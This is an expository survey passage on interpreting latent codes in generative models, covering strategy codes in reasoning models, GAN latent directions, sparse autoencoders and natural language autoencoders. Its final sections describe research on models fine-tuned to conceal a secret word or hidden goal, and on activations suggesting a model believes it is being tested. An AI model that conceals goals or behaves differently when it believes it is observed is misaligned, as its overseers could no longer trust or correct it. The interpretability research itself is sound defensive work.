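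They tested the method on six kinds of problem, including sorting a list, adding numbers and finding a path through a grid, with three strategies for each. They first trained two small Qwen2.5 models on solutions that used the strategies equally often, then fitted the router and generator to the models' own responses. They used the strategy labels only for evaluation. To test whether z had a stable meaning, they drew a value of z for one problem, reused it on another problem of the same kind, and checked whether the two solutions followed the same strategy. A generator that ignored z would pass this test about a third of the time if it used the three strategies equally often.

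Standard variational training kept the solutions valid but left z unused or unrelated to the strategies. The new objective also kept them valid, and the same z tended to give the same strategy on different problems. Results were worse when the training emphasised easily predicted tokens instead, which supports the idea that the hard-to-predict tokens contain the choice of strategy.

The meaning of z was stable only within one kind of task. The same region of codes could represent one strategy for sorting and an unrelated one for addition, so a researcher would have to interpret the code separately for each task.

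The benchmark is also easier than ordinary text. In its training data, the problem and the strategy together determine the whole solution, so correct solutions to the same problem differ only in strategy. Reasoning written by people or large language models also varies in wording, layout and amount of detail. These differences create hard-to-predict tokens too, and z might encode them instead of the strategy. Altabaa and Lafferty leave open whether the method works on open-ended reasoning.

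Choosing a good run could also be difficult. The reported results are for each method's best run over several values of β, but a researcher without strategy labels couldn't measure which run matched the strategies best. Prediction loss on the hard tokens might be a substitute, because runs with a lower loss generally matched the strategies better, and computing it requires no labels.

Altabaa and Lafferty's theory, which they describe as preliminary, gives conditions under which training must recover the strategies. It assumes that the strategy can be identified from the finished response. It scores each possible encoder by how much information its code gives about the response beyond what the problem gives, minus a penalty for needing a complicated router or generator. Training succeeds if the true strategies score higher than every substantially different code. In open-ended text, a code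 that specified the exact wording would give more information about the response than the strategy does, so only the complexity penalty could rule it out. The theory uses this penalty as a stand-in for the network's design and training, and doesn't show that real networks favour strategies over wording.

Even a perfect fit would not show that the original model chooses a strategy in advance. Altabaa and Lafferty found that simple probes could often identify the strategy from the original model's activations, especially where the solution was carrying it out. But by then the model has processed its own first steps, which may already reveal the strategy. Before the response begins, the activations depend only on the problem. If the model uses each strategy a third of the time on that problem, they can't contain the choice, because it is made later, when random sampling picks the first token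 that distinguishes the strategies. The fitted generator receives z before it writes anything, so it can reproduce the original model's responses while arriving at them in a different way.

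## Do the codes of image generators correspond to concepts people recognise?

Researchers can test claims about what an image generator's code means by changing the code and seeing how the picture changes. Radford and colleagues' glasses direction passed such a test in 2015, but they judged the pictures by eye. Later researchers measured how well directions match attributes and found several ways in which they fail to match.

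### Finding a direction with labels

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced the InterFaceGAN method in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* and applied it mainly to Progressive GAN, a face generator that came before StyleGAN and has a code of 512 numbers.

1. Draw 500,000 codes from the prior and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for pose, smiling, age, gender and eyeglasses, using a network trained on labelled photographs of celebrities.
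3. For each attribute, keep the codes of the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Fit a flat boundary between the two groups of codes, using 70% of them, and test it on the rest.

The result is a direction n, of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary. The dot product n·z shows which side of the boundary a code z lies on and how far away it is. If n is (0.8, 0.6), n·z is 2.0 for the code (1, 2) and −0.5 for the code (−1, 0.5), so the two codes lie on opposite sides. Adding αn to a code raises n·z by α.

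| Accuracy of the boundary (%) | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear cases, held out | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| 480,000 random codes | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The clear cases exclude faces that are hard to classify, such as middle-aged ones, so they make the boundaries look sharper than they are. The 80.1% result for eyeglasses on random codes is weaker than it seems, because Progressive GAN rarely generates glasses and always predicting "no glasses" might score higher.

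Moving the codes gives better evidence. When Shen and colleagues added multiples of n to a code, the face gradually turned, aged or began to smile, although the boundary had come from only two groups of faces. If the boundary had relied on a feature that often accompanies smiling, moving the code would have changed that feature instead of the smile.

According to Shen and colleagues, an edited face no longer looks like the same person once its code is more than about 5 units from the boundary. Fewer than one in a million codes drawn from the prior are that far away, so we can learn little from these images about how the generator normally works.

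### Attributes that change together

Moving a face along the age direction also tended to make it look male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. The dot product of two unit-length directions measures this overlap. It was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. Pose and smiling overlapped very little with the other attributes.

These numbers also provide a check on the method. If each attribute depends on the code through n·z, the correlation between two attributes across random faces should equal n₁·n₂. The measured correlations were 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47, slightly below the predictions. Shen and colleagues trace these correlations to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

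When changing one attribute also changed a second, researchers could often prevent this by subtraction. If n₁ and n₂ are the unit directions for the two attributes, moving along n₁ − (n₁·n₂) n₂ leaves the score for the second unchanged. For age and gender, n₁·n₂ is 0.49, so adding this vector to the code raises the age score by 1 − 0.49² = 0.76 instead of 1, and the face grows older without becoming more male. But the researcher has to know which attributes to protect. If hair colour also changes with age and nobody has measured it, the corrected direction will still change hair colour.

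The subtraction failed on StyleGAN's style vectors, although these generally separate attributes better than its original codes. The age direction was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Moving along the age direction still added glasses, which shows that almost perpendicular directions can mix concepts.

### Finding directions without labels

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) first looked for directions, then considered what they might mean. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA doesn't help with codes from the usual prior, because they vary equally in every direction. StyleGAN's style vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so Härkönen and colleagues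 computed a million of them and applied PCA. For BigGAN, which has no mapping network, they applied PCA to an early layer's activations and then found the matching directions in the code.

In one test on generated images of cats, holding the first eight components fixed and randomising the other 504 changed the cat's appearance and the background but kept the pose and camera angle roughly the same. Randomising only the first eight had the opposite effect. When eight random directions were used instead, fixing them preserved almost nothing, and randomising them changed almost nothing.

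Part of this contrast is automatic, because PCA picks the eight directions with the most variation, while eight random directions in a 512-dimensional space contain about 1.6% of it on average. But PCA doesn't require the largest components to control pose and the others appearance, so this separation is evidence about the generator.

Individual components matched concepts less cleanly. One of the largest in a face generator changed both gender and head rotation, even though the components were almost statistically independent. This fits the theory of rotated codes, in which independence alone does not identify the readable coordinates. Applying the component to only the first three layers gave a purer head rotation. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that GANSpace's directions can be highly entangled,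 and that replacing PCA with independent component analysis separated them better.

Härkönen and colleagues documented several other limits:

- Making a car look sportier also gave it an open road as a background, perhaps because marketing photographs pair the two. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.
- A direction that added wrinkles to adults did almost nothing to children, and one for makeup had little or no effect on male faces. The same step can thus have different effects from different starting codes.
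- They found no direction that moved a face sideways in the picture, because the training photographs were all carefully aligned.
- In BigGAN, a direction that made pictures bluer could suggest winter for one kind of object and night for another.

### Training part of the code to be recoverable

These directions come from generators whose training did nothing to make the code readable. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, changed the training instead. They split the generator's input into noise z and a small code c, and rewarded the generator for making c recoverable from the image. The objective, as *Where and What?* (2021) writes it, is

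V(G, D) − β I(c; G(c, z))

where V is the usual adversarial loss, β sets the strength of the reward, and I is the mutual information between the code and the image. Computing I exactly would require the posterior for c, so a network Q estimates that posterior and gives a lower bound:

I(c; x) ≥ H(c) + E[ log Q(c|x) ]

H(c) is the entropy of the code, which measures how uncertain the code is before we see the image. Suppose c is a choice among ten equally likely values, so H(c) is log 10 = 2.303. If Q gives each value a probability of 0.1 for every image, the bound is zero. If Q always gives the correct value a probability of 0.9, the bound is 2.303 − 0.105 = 2.197. Training can raise the bound by improving Q or by making the generator's images depend more clearly on c.

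Q encodes only c, so the generator can use the noise in ways that no encoder could reverse. This avoids some of the restriction that joint matching places on the whole code. *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (2017) describes the benefit as a two-way mapping between images and interpretable dimensions. But Q, like a latent regressor, learns from generated images, so its accuracy on photographs has to be tested separately.

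The reward also doesn't determine what c means. If c is Gaussian, rotating it changes neither the adversarial loss nor the mutual information. The learned codes were still readable. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) reports that on handwritten digits the code captured the type of digit, its rotation and its width. Chen and colleagues report that on celebrity faces it captured hairstyles, glasses and emotions. Since the objective doesn't favour these codes over rotated versions of them, the readability must come from something else, such as the design of the networks, the choice of prior for c, or the structure of the images. People still had to look at the pictures to find out what each number in the code did.

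### Encoding pictures pasted together from parts

Chai, Wulff and Isola (*Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs*, 2021) used an encoder to study which parts of a scene a generator can vary separately. They froze the generator and trained the encoder on generated images to recover both the image and its code. During training, they hid random regions of the images and gave the encoder a map of the missing pixels.

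They then made collages, for example combining the sky from one picture of a church, the building from another and a tree from a third. The encoder turned each collage into a code, and the generator turned the code into a picture. The parts usually survived in some form, but the seams disappeared, misaligned pieces moved into place and gaps were filled. The table gives FID scores, where lower means more realistic.

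| Generator and subject | Collages | After encoding and generating | Ordinary generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, living rooms | 72.82 | 14.90 | 13.17 |
| StyleGAN2, churches | 15.66 | 6.09 | 3.90 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 92.15 | 24.09 | 2.86 |

Chai and colleagues tested whether parts of an image are independent by replacing one part of a face with the same part from 20 other faces and measuring how much the rest of the picture varied. For Progressive GAN, the variation was 0.030 when they replaced the nose and 0.038 for the mouth, but 0.170 for the hair and 0.177 for the skin. With cars, changing the colour of the rear door changed the whole body, while changing a tyre had only a local effect. This suggests that the generator's code sets one colour for the whole car.

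The encoder may be responsible for some of this. It was trained only on ordinary outputs of the generator, so it tends to produce the code of an ordinary picture even when the collage is strange. Chai and colleagues found that searching for a code by gradient descent generally matched the collages more closely than the encoder did, but produced less realistic pictures. Generators can therefore draw stranger pictures than the encoder's codes produce. The encoder's training also matters. An encoder trained without the map of missing pixels could not complete a picture of a horse whose head was hidden, even with the same generator.

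If the encoder and generator reconstruct a car with one red door as an entirely red car, we learn that generated cars usually have one colour, but the generator may still have a code for a two-coloured car. A search of the codes that also failed to find one would be stronger evidence that none exists.

Chai and colleagues also tested why gender and smiling are entangled in generated faces. Men smile less often than women in the CelebA-HQ photographs, and the generated faces showed the same imbalance. The researchers used their encoder to swap mouths in the photographs so that the smiling rates were more equal, then trained a new generator on the edited photographs. Its faces were more balanced, though the change was larger for men. This is better evidence than a correlation alone that the generator learned the link from its data. The result relies on an automatic smile detector, which tends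 to overestimate smiling.

### Separating objects from backgrounds

Most evidence for claims about directions comes from selected pictures or an attribute classifier. Segmentation marks the pixels that belong to an object, so its results can be compared with independently made outlines. In *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models*, Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2020) looked for a direction in BigBiGAN's code that separates objects from backgrounds. They started with 120 candidate directions from a method in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020). That method had found a direction in BigGAN that turns the background white.

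For each candidate direction, Voynov and colleagues moved many codes along it and tried to explain the change in every pixel by one of two colour transformations. This works well for a direction that brightens objects and darkens backgrounds, but not for one that turns an object, because the pixels move. It also works for a direction that brightens everything, but the two transformations are then nearly the same. They therefore kept the 70% of directions that fit best and chose the one among them whose two transformations differed most.

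The chosen direction divides the pixels of any generated image into two groups. Voynov and colleagues used these divisions to train an ordinary segmentation network, which they then tested on photographs. They scored it by dividing the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, so 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.683 on birds and 0.540 on flowers.

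Voynov and colleagues then used BigBiGAN's encoder to encode photographs of birds or flowers, and generated training images from nearby codes instead of random ones, which raised the scores to 0.710 and 0.804. The encoder's codes only need to be roughly right, because a code that produces a different flower is still useful for training on flowers.

The scores are for the segmentation network, which may average out mistakes in its training examples, so they don't directly measure how cleanly the direction separates objects. When Voynov and colleagues compared the generated outlines with those of a strong existing segmentation model, the overlap was only 0.412, which they attribute to noise in the generated data.

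Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models*, applied a different search to twelve generators. They note that a person picked the direction by hand in the original preprint of the BigBiGAN work. Their method instead searches for a direction that keeps edges in place while changing the brightness of the centre and the border in opposite ways. It needs no labels, but it assumes that objects are usually in the middle of the picture.

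With one direction per generator, BigBiGAN scored 0.601 on birds, while the other six generators trained on ImageNet scored between 0.159 and 0.459. BigBiGAN was the only one of the seven trained by joint matching, but the generators also differ in design and several receive a class label as an extra input, so these scores can't establish that joint matching makes codes more readable.

### How much people contribute

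In InterFaceGAN, people choose the concepts before the search begins. Shen and colleagues could study smiling and glasses because someone had already labelled these in photographs. They also labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand and found a direction for image quality. Moving along it repaired some of the faces. The method seems able to find a direction for many properties people can label, but it can't reveal a property nobody thought to label.

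With GANSpace, people do this work at the end, when they move sliders, choose which layers to change and name the directions that make sense to them. This can reveal controls that nobody had asked for, which is an advantage when studying an unfamiliar generator. However, Härkönen and colleagues show examples and don't count how many directions people could name or test whether different people would choose the same names. The first 100 components were enough to describe a face's overall appearance, and the other 412 made subtle changes, many of which may have no ordinary name.

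The segmentation methods choose a direction without labels, but the researchers built the concept into the search by specifying how objects and backgrounds should differ. With all these methods, the generator's code contains directions that reliably affect images, and people decide which of them count as concepts. There is good evidence that directions match a few familiar attributes, especially in aligned photographs of faces, but much weaker evidence that people could read a complete code.

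These results also come from adversarial generators and may not carry over to diffusion models. In samplers such as DDPM, most of the information is in the later random draws, so moving the starting noise along a direction could have little effect on the finished picture, even if the model's activations clearly represent smiling or age.

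## Do encoders trained on language-model activations find concepts the model uses?

A language model computes its activations from text, without sampling a latent code. Researchers can still assume that the activations have a simple hidden structure and train an encoder to infer it. A sparse autoencoder assumes that each activation x is roughly a sum of a few feature directions:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

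Each direction f is supposed to stand for a concept, such as "legal terminology", and its strength a is the degree to which that concept is present. For any one activation, nearly all the strengths are zero. The list of strengths is the latent code of this assumed generative model, and the encoder has to infer which strengths are nonzero and how large they are.

Activations usually represent many more features than they have numbers, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular. This makes inference harder, but inference may still be possible because so few features are active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million concepts of which 100 are active. A nonlinear method could recover them from about 920 numbers, while a linear one would need about 20,000, and a typical transformer's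 activations have 4,096.

The usual encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear decoder then multiplies the strengths z by the learned directions, which together form the dictionary, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ| ]

where λ sets the penalty for using more or stronger features. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

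Unlike joint matching, a sparse autoencoder trains directly on reconstruction error. A BiGAN generator turns codes into images, so every generated image has a correct code. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator chooses to model each activation x as a sum of feature directions. The language model produced x by passing text through many layers, and it may never have added up anything like these directions. An accurate reconstruction shows only that such sums approximate the activations well.

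### What one-step inference misses

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the sparse autoencoder as amortised inference that returns a single list of feature strengths instead of a posterior. Like other amortised encoders, the sparse autoencoder gives up some accuracy for speed.

Suppose two features have unit-length directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6. A simple encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the activation. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, feature 2 gets a false score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 removes the false score but also hides feature 2 when it alone is active at strength 0.5.

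| Truly active | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Detected with a threshold of 0.6 | Found by iterative inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Feature 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Feature 2 at 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Neither | 0 and 0.5 |
| Feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Both | 1 and 0.5 |

The iterative method in the last column, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the feature with the highest score, subtracts its contribution and scores the features again on what remains. When both features are active, it first picks feature 1 at a strength of 1.3, which leaves (0, 0.4). Feature 2 now has a score of 0.32, so the method adds it and fits both strengths together, which gives the correct values of 1 and 0.5. When only one feature is active, nothing remains after the first subtraction, so the inactive feature has no false score to remove.

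A trained encoder can avoid the problem in this small case, because its weights need not equal the feature directions. The weights (0, 1.25) give a score of 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. But if we add a third feature so that feature 2's direction lies between the other two, any weights that give features 1 and 3 a score of zero or less also give feature 2 a score of zero or less. The encoder then needs a threshold again, which removes weak features.

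O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved more generally that if at least two features can be active at once and there are more features than numbers in the activation, the usual encoder can't recover every sparse code, even when a slower method could. The encoder computes its scores with a single matrix multiplication, so they vary along no more dimensions than the activation has, and replacing negative scores with zero isn't enough to undo this compression.

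They measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, three of them active, compressed into eight numbers. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer produced codes that correlated nearly 10% better with the true codes than the usual encoder's did. Optimising each code separately did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which solves for each code iteratively, scored over 10% higher than the rest.

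O'Neill and colleagues also compared the usual encoder, an encoder with a hidden layer, and sparse coding on activations from GPT-2 Small. For each of 500 features per method, one language model wrote an explanation from examples, and another used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two methods. So a more complicated encoder doesn't necessarily make features less readable. But the experiment doesn't show that more accurate inference makes them more readable, because sparse coding did best on the artificial data but no better than the usual encoder on GPT-2's activations. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained the sparse coding poorly.

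### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2024 paper, now consider the dictionary the main problem. They trained on artificial data that left out certain combinations of features. For example, features 1 and 2 appeared together, as did 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 appeared together only in the test. An iterative method given the true dictionary allowed about 97% accuracy in classifying the new combinations, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 features. Given a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the same method did not meaningfully improve on the autoencoder's own encoder, because the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong and inference can only improve how they are combined.

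Iterative methods learned the dictionary well when it had few features. With 100 features, training on 1,000 examples raised the average correlation with the true codes from about 0.5 to about 0.98, and sparse autoencoders did not match this even with more data. With 10,000 features, the correlation fell to about 0.3.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes most of the shortfall in larger models to the encoder. It keeps the dictionary but replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, then measures how much of the language model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation. With a highly compressed dictionary, this change raised the score by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. This is compatible with the finding of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who measure whether the codes are true rather than how well they reconstruct the activation.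 Better inference can improve a reconstruction even if the dictionary is wrong. Orthogonal matching pursuit is much slower than the trained encoder, processing about 13,000 tokens per second compared with 1.8 million.

### Planted features

We don't know a language model's true features, or whether it has any, so researchers test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from features they chose.

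Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and how many were active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other leading designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none; one found only 3 of the 3,200 directions to within 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8). When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a concept such as deception may be rare in the training text.

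The training objective can also favour the wrong features. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), and every text about a dog also activates "animal". The activation for a dog is then (1, 1). The true code uses two features with a total strength of 2, but a single merged feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives the same activation with a strength of 1.41. The merged code is sparser and reconstructs the activation just as well, so it should score better on the training objective.

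Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for merging of this kind in 200 training runs on nested features. None of the runs merged features or recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned direction closest to a true one typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5–0.7 with it, and the codes had about ten times too many active features. Trained autoencoders may therefore fail in ways that an analysis of the objective's minimum does not predict.

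Other results are more favourable. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes a training method that recovered nearly all of 4,096 planted features from 128-dimensional activations. Only three features were active in each example, which probably made the task easier. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that full recovery requires extremely sparse features, and proposes a reweighted loss that helps when features are less sparse.

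These tests use simple data, and real features may be correlated in ways that make recovery harder. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a more realistic set of planted features. The version that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses to check other benchmarks has 16,384 features, some of which can be active only when a more general "parent" feature is. One score measures whether the learned directions match the true ones, and another measures whether features are active on the right examples, so a researcher can tell whether errors come from the dictionary or from inference.

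### Random networks and random directions

A high score on a test can't show that features come from learning if features from an untrained network also score highly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain each feature, then tested whether it could use the explanation to recognise words that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random and trained networks got similar scores. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random vector every time a word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

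A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so a feature for a single word can be easy to interpret. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature, and found that features became less tied to single words in later layers of trained networks but not of random ones. The explanation scores did not capture this difference. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that the scores differed between the two.

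*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison of trained and random networks, using Pythia-1B. Autoencoders for the trained network did much better on most tests that used labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automated explanations. Autoencoders for the random network scored higher on one test, which measures whether removing selected features affects only the intended classifier. Sparse autoencoder features were also significantly easier to explain than individual neurons or principal components, so the method seems to make activations more readable, but it is harder to show that it finds the units the model computes with.

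Korznikov and colleagues instead left the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and compared four versions of the autoencoder. The explained variance in the table is for one autoencoder design, and the editing scores are for another.

| Version of the autoencoder | Explained variance | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
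| Directions held near random starting points | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test starts from a fact such as Paris being in France. It transfers some of the feature strengths for "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Training determines which strengths to transfer, and with more than 70,000 features available, a suitable combination may exist even if no single feature represents "country". Having many features also helps in probing tests, where researchers pick the one feature that best predicts a concept. In those tests, random and trained directions both reached 70% accuracy.

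Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, and the results with planted features support this conclusion. But the version that nearly matches full training is not very random. Training can move each direction until its cosine with its starting direction is 0.8, at which point it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. Training could therefore put a good deal of information into these directions. Reconstruction and editing were both clearly worse when the directions were completely random.

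### Stability across training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and Korznikov and colleagues cite this work when they list high sensitivity to initialisation among known problems. If two autoencoders trained on the same activations give different features, at most one of them can have found the features the model uses. Two runs could also agree on the same wrong features, so Nelson and colleagues' distinction between statistical and structural identifiability applies here.

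Korznikov and colleagues observed that the autoencoder's loss stops improving early in training, while many of its directions are still near their random starting points. They hypothesize that small adjustments are enough for a good reconstruction, in which case a different random start would lead to a different dictionary.

Stability depends on the dictionary as well as the encoder. If the dictionary is fixed and keeps sparse codes distinct, iterative inference can find the unique sparse code for each activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that identifying the dictionary is a separate problem, which requires sufficiently sparse and varied data and a training method that finds the solution. In their experiments, only finding the codes for a fixed dictionary has been feasible at scale.

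### Comparison with simple probes

If an autoencoder has separated the model's concepts, they should be easier to detect from its features than with a linear probe trained directly on the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as sorting news by topic and biographies by profession. The table shows mean test accuracy.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
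|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Features from iterative sparse coding | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The autoencoder did no better than raw activations on the smaller model and was a percentage point worse on the larger one, in line with earlier results by Kantamneni and colleagues. Sparse coding did better than both, but it beat raw activations by less than 0.2 points.

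Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect sparse features to help most when concepts appear in new combinations. On such combinations in their artificial data, with up to 500 features, classifiers using iteratively learned features reached 92% accuracy, compared with 83% for linear probes. No public benchmark tests this for concepts in ordinary text, so we don't know whether the advantage holds there.

An autoencoder can also suggest concepts that nobody had thought to label, which the classification tests don't measure. The tests do show that, for a known concept with labelled examples, a probe works about as well as an autoencoder and takes fewer resources.

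### From finding a feature to changing behaviour

A feature can track a concept accurately without affecting the model's output, so researchers also change the feature's strength and observe what the model generates. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores features by how well an explanation predicts the effect of this change. Scores were higher in layers closer to the output. The effects of changing random directions could not be explained even in those layers, so the test distinguishes a sparse autoencoder's features from random directions.

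Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, compared where behaviours can be detected with where they can be changed across a whole model. They attached 482 "lenses", small trained decoders that turn an activation into a prediction about the next token, to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The components where a behaviour was easiest to detect were not necessarily those where changing an activation altered it most. A researcher who finds a concept with an encoder therefore has to test its effect separately, and may need to intervene elsewhere in the model.

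### Encoders that write descriptions

People have to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features, usually by reading the texts that activate them. Some newer encoders produce words directly. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes activation oracles as LatentQA-trained models that accept arbitrary questions, so a user could ask an oracle whether an activation contains a secret word or a hidden goal.

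Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. These use an English description as the latent code. A verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies their method to Qwen3-8B, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how Anthropic prepared the training data.

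1. Both networks start as copies of the target language model. They learn from pairs of an activation and a summary, written by Claude, of the text leading up to it.
2. The verbaliser writes a group of descriptions for each new activation (eight in the Qwen3-8B experiments).
3. The reconstructor turns every description into an activation, and the squared error measures how far it is from the original.
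4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with low errors, while the reconstructor trains to predict the activation from the description.

Training requires reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words, which also keeps joint matching from applying directly to text. As with a sparse autoencoder, the investigator supplies the generative model, and the target model did not produce its activation from an English description.

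One test of these methods uses "Taboo" models, which researchers have fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and describes the difference in words. This revealed the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved results on models held out from that training. The method could also recover the goal of fine-tuning before the model had generated any tokens. It detected broadly harmful behaviour better than a baseline without access to the activations, but not as well as the best existing methods for comparing models.

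Hidden words are a strong test because the researchers know the right answer and the model's output omits it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also tests subtler information, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay speaks. The activation nearly always determines the text in principle, so a verbaliser might recover clues from the essay and guess the language itself, even if the target model had never inferred it. To check for this, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B the same questions in 32 phrasings, giving it either the essay or descriptions of several activations from the essay. If Qwen3-8B can answer from the descriptions but not from the essay, the verbaliser has contributed something that direct questioning missed.

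### Telling reading from invention

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbaliser writes "French" for German text and "German" for French text, and the reconstructor learns the same swap. The reconstructor then recovers both kinds of activation perfectly, just as the swapped encoder in the coin example works with a swapped generator. Starting training from Claude's summaries makes such a simple swap unlikely, but later training doesn't penalise it.

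*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such private codes do develop. In artificial tasks where the truth was known, verbalisers and reconstructors trained together came to rely on false wording. The share of claims that the reconstruction depended on exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30–0.80. Two natural changes to training did not fix this. One rewarded the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depended on, but the score rose because the metric counted different sentences.

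In the same paper's test for individual claims, a researcher reverses one claim in a description, for example by changing "the speaker is angry" to "the speaker is calm", and runs the reconstructor again. If the error hardly changes, the good reconstruction was no evidence for that claim. On a released verbaliser for Qwen-2.5-7B, descriptions reconstructed activations well above chance, but mainly through their gist. A large change in error doesn't show that a claim is true, because in a private code a false claim can also matter a great deal to the reconstruction.

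*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) collects further evidence that a description can identify an activation without describing it well. In Chalnev's work, descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Anurin found that released verbalisers largely summarised their input and often quoted passages that were not in it. One model's descriptions still worked with another model's reconstructor, but the swap lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the content is therefore ordinary English that both reconstructors can use, but some of what reinforcement learning adds works only for the pair that trained together.

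Even an intervention may not settle what a description means. Suppose a verbaliser describes an activation as the model's belief that someone is testing it. Researchers remove the corresponding part of the activation, and the model behaves as if it were in ordinary use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that removing a feature for artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would give the same result, because that feature also differs between tests and ordinary use. Separating these explanations would take prompts that look artificial but are clearly not tests, and realistic prompts that are clearly tests.

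### Decoding reasoning that isn't in words

Most language models that reason step by step write the steps out. Latent reasoning models instead feed the final activation at one position directly back as the next input. These activations are an attractive target for interpretability because the answer depends on them if the method works as intended.

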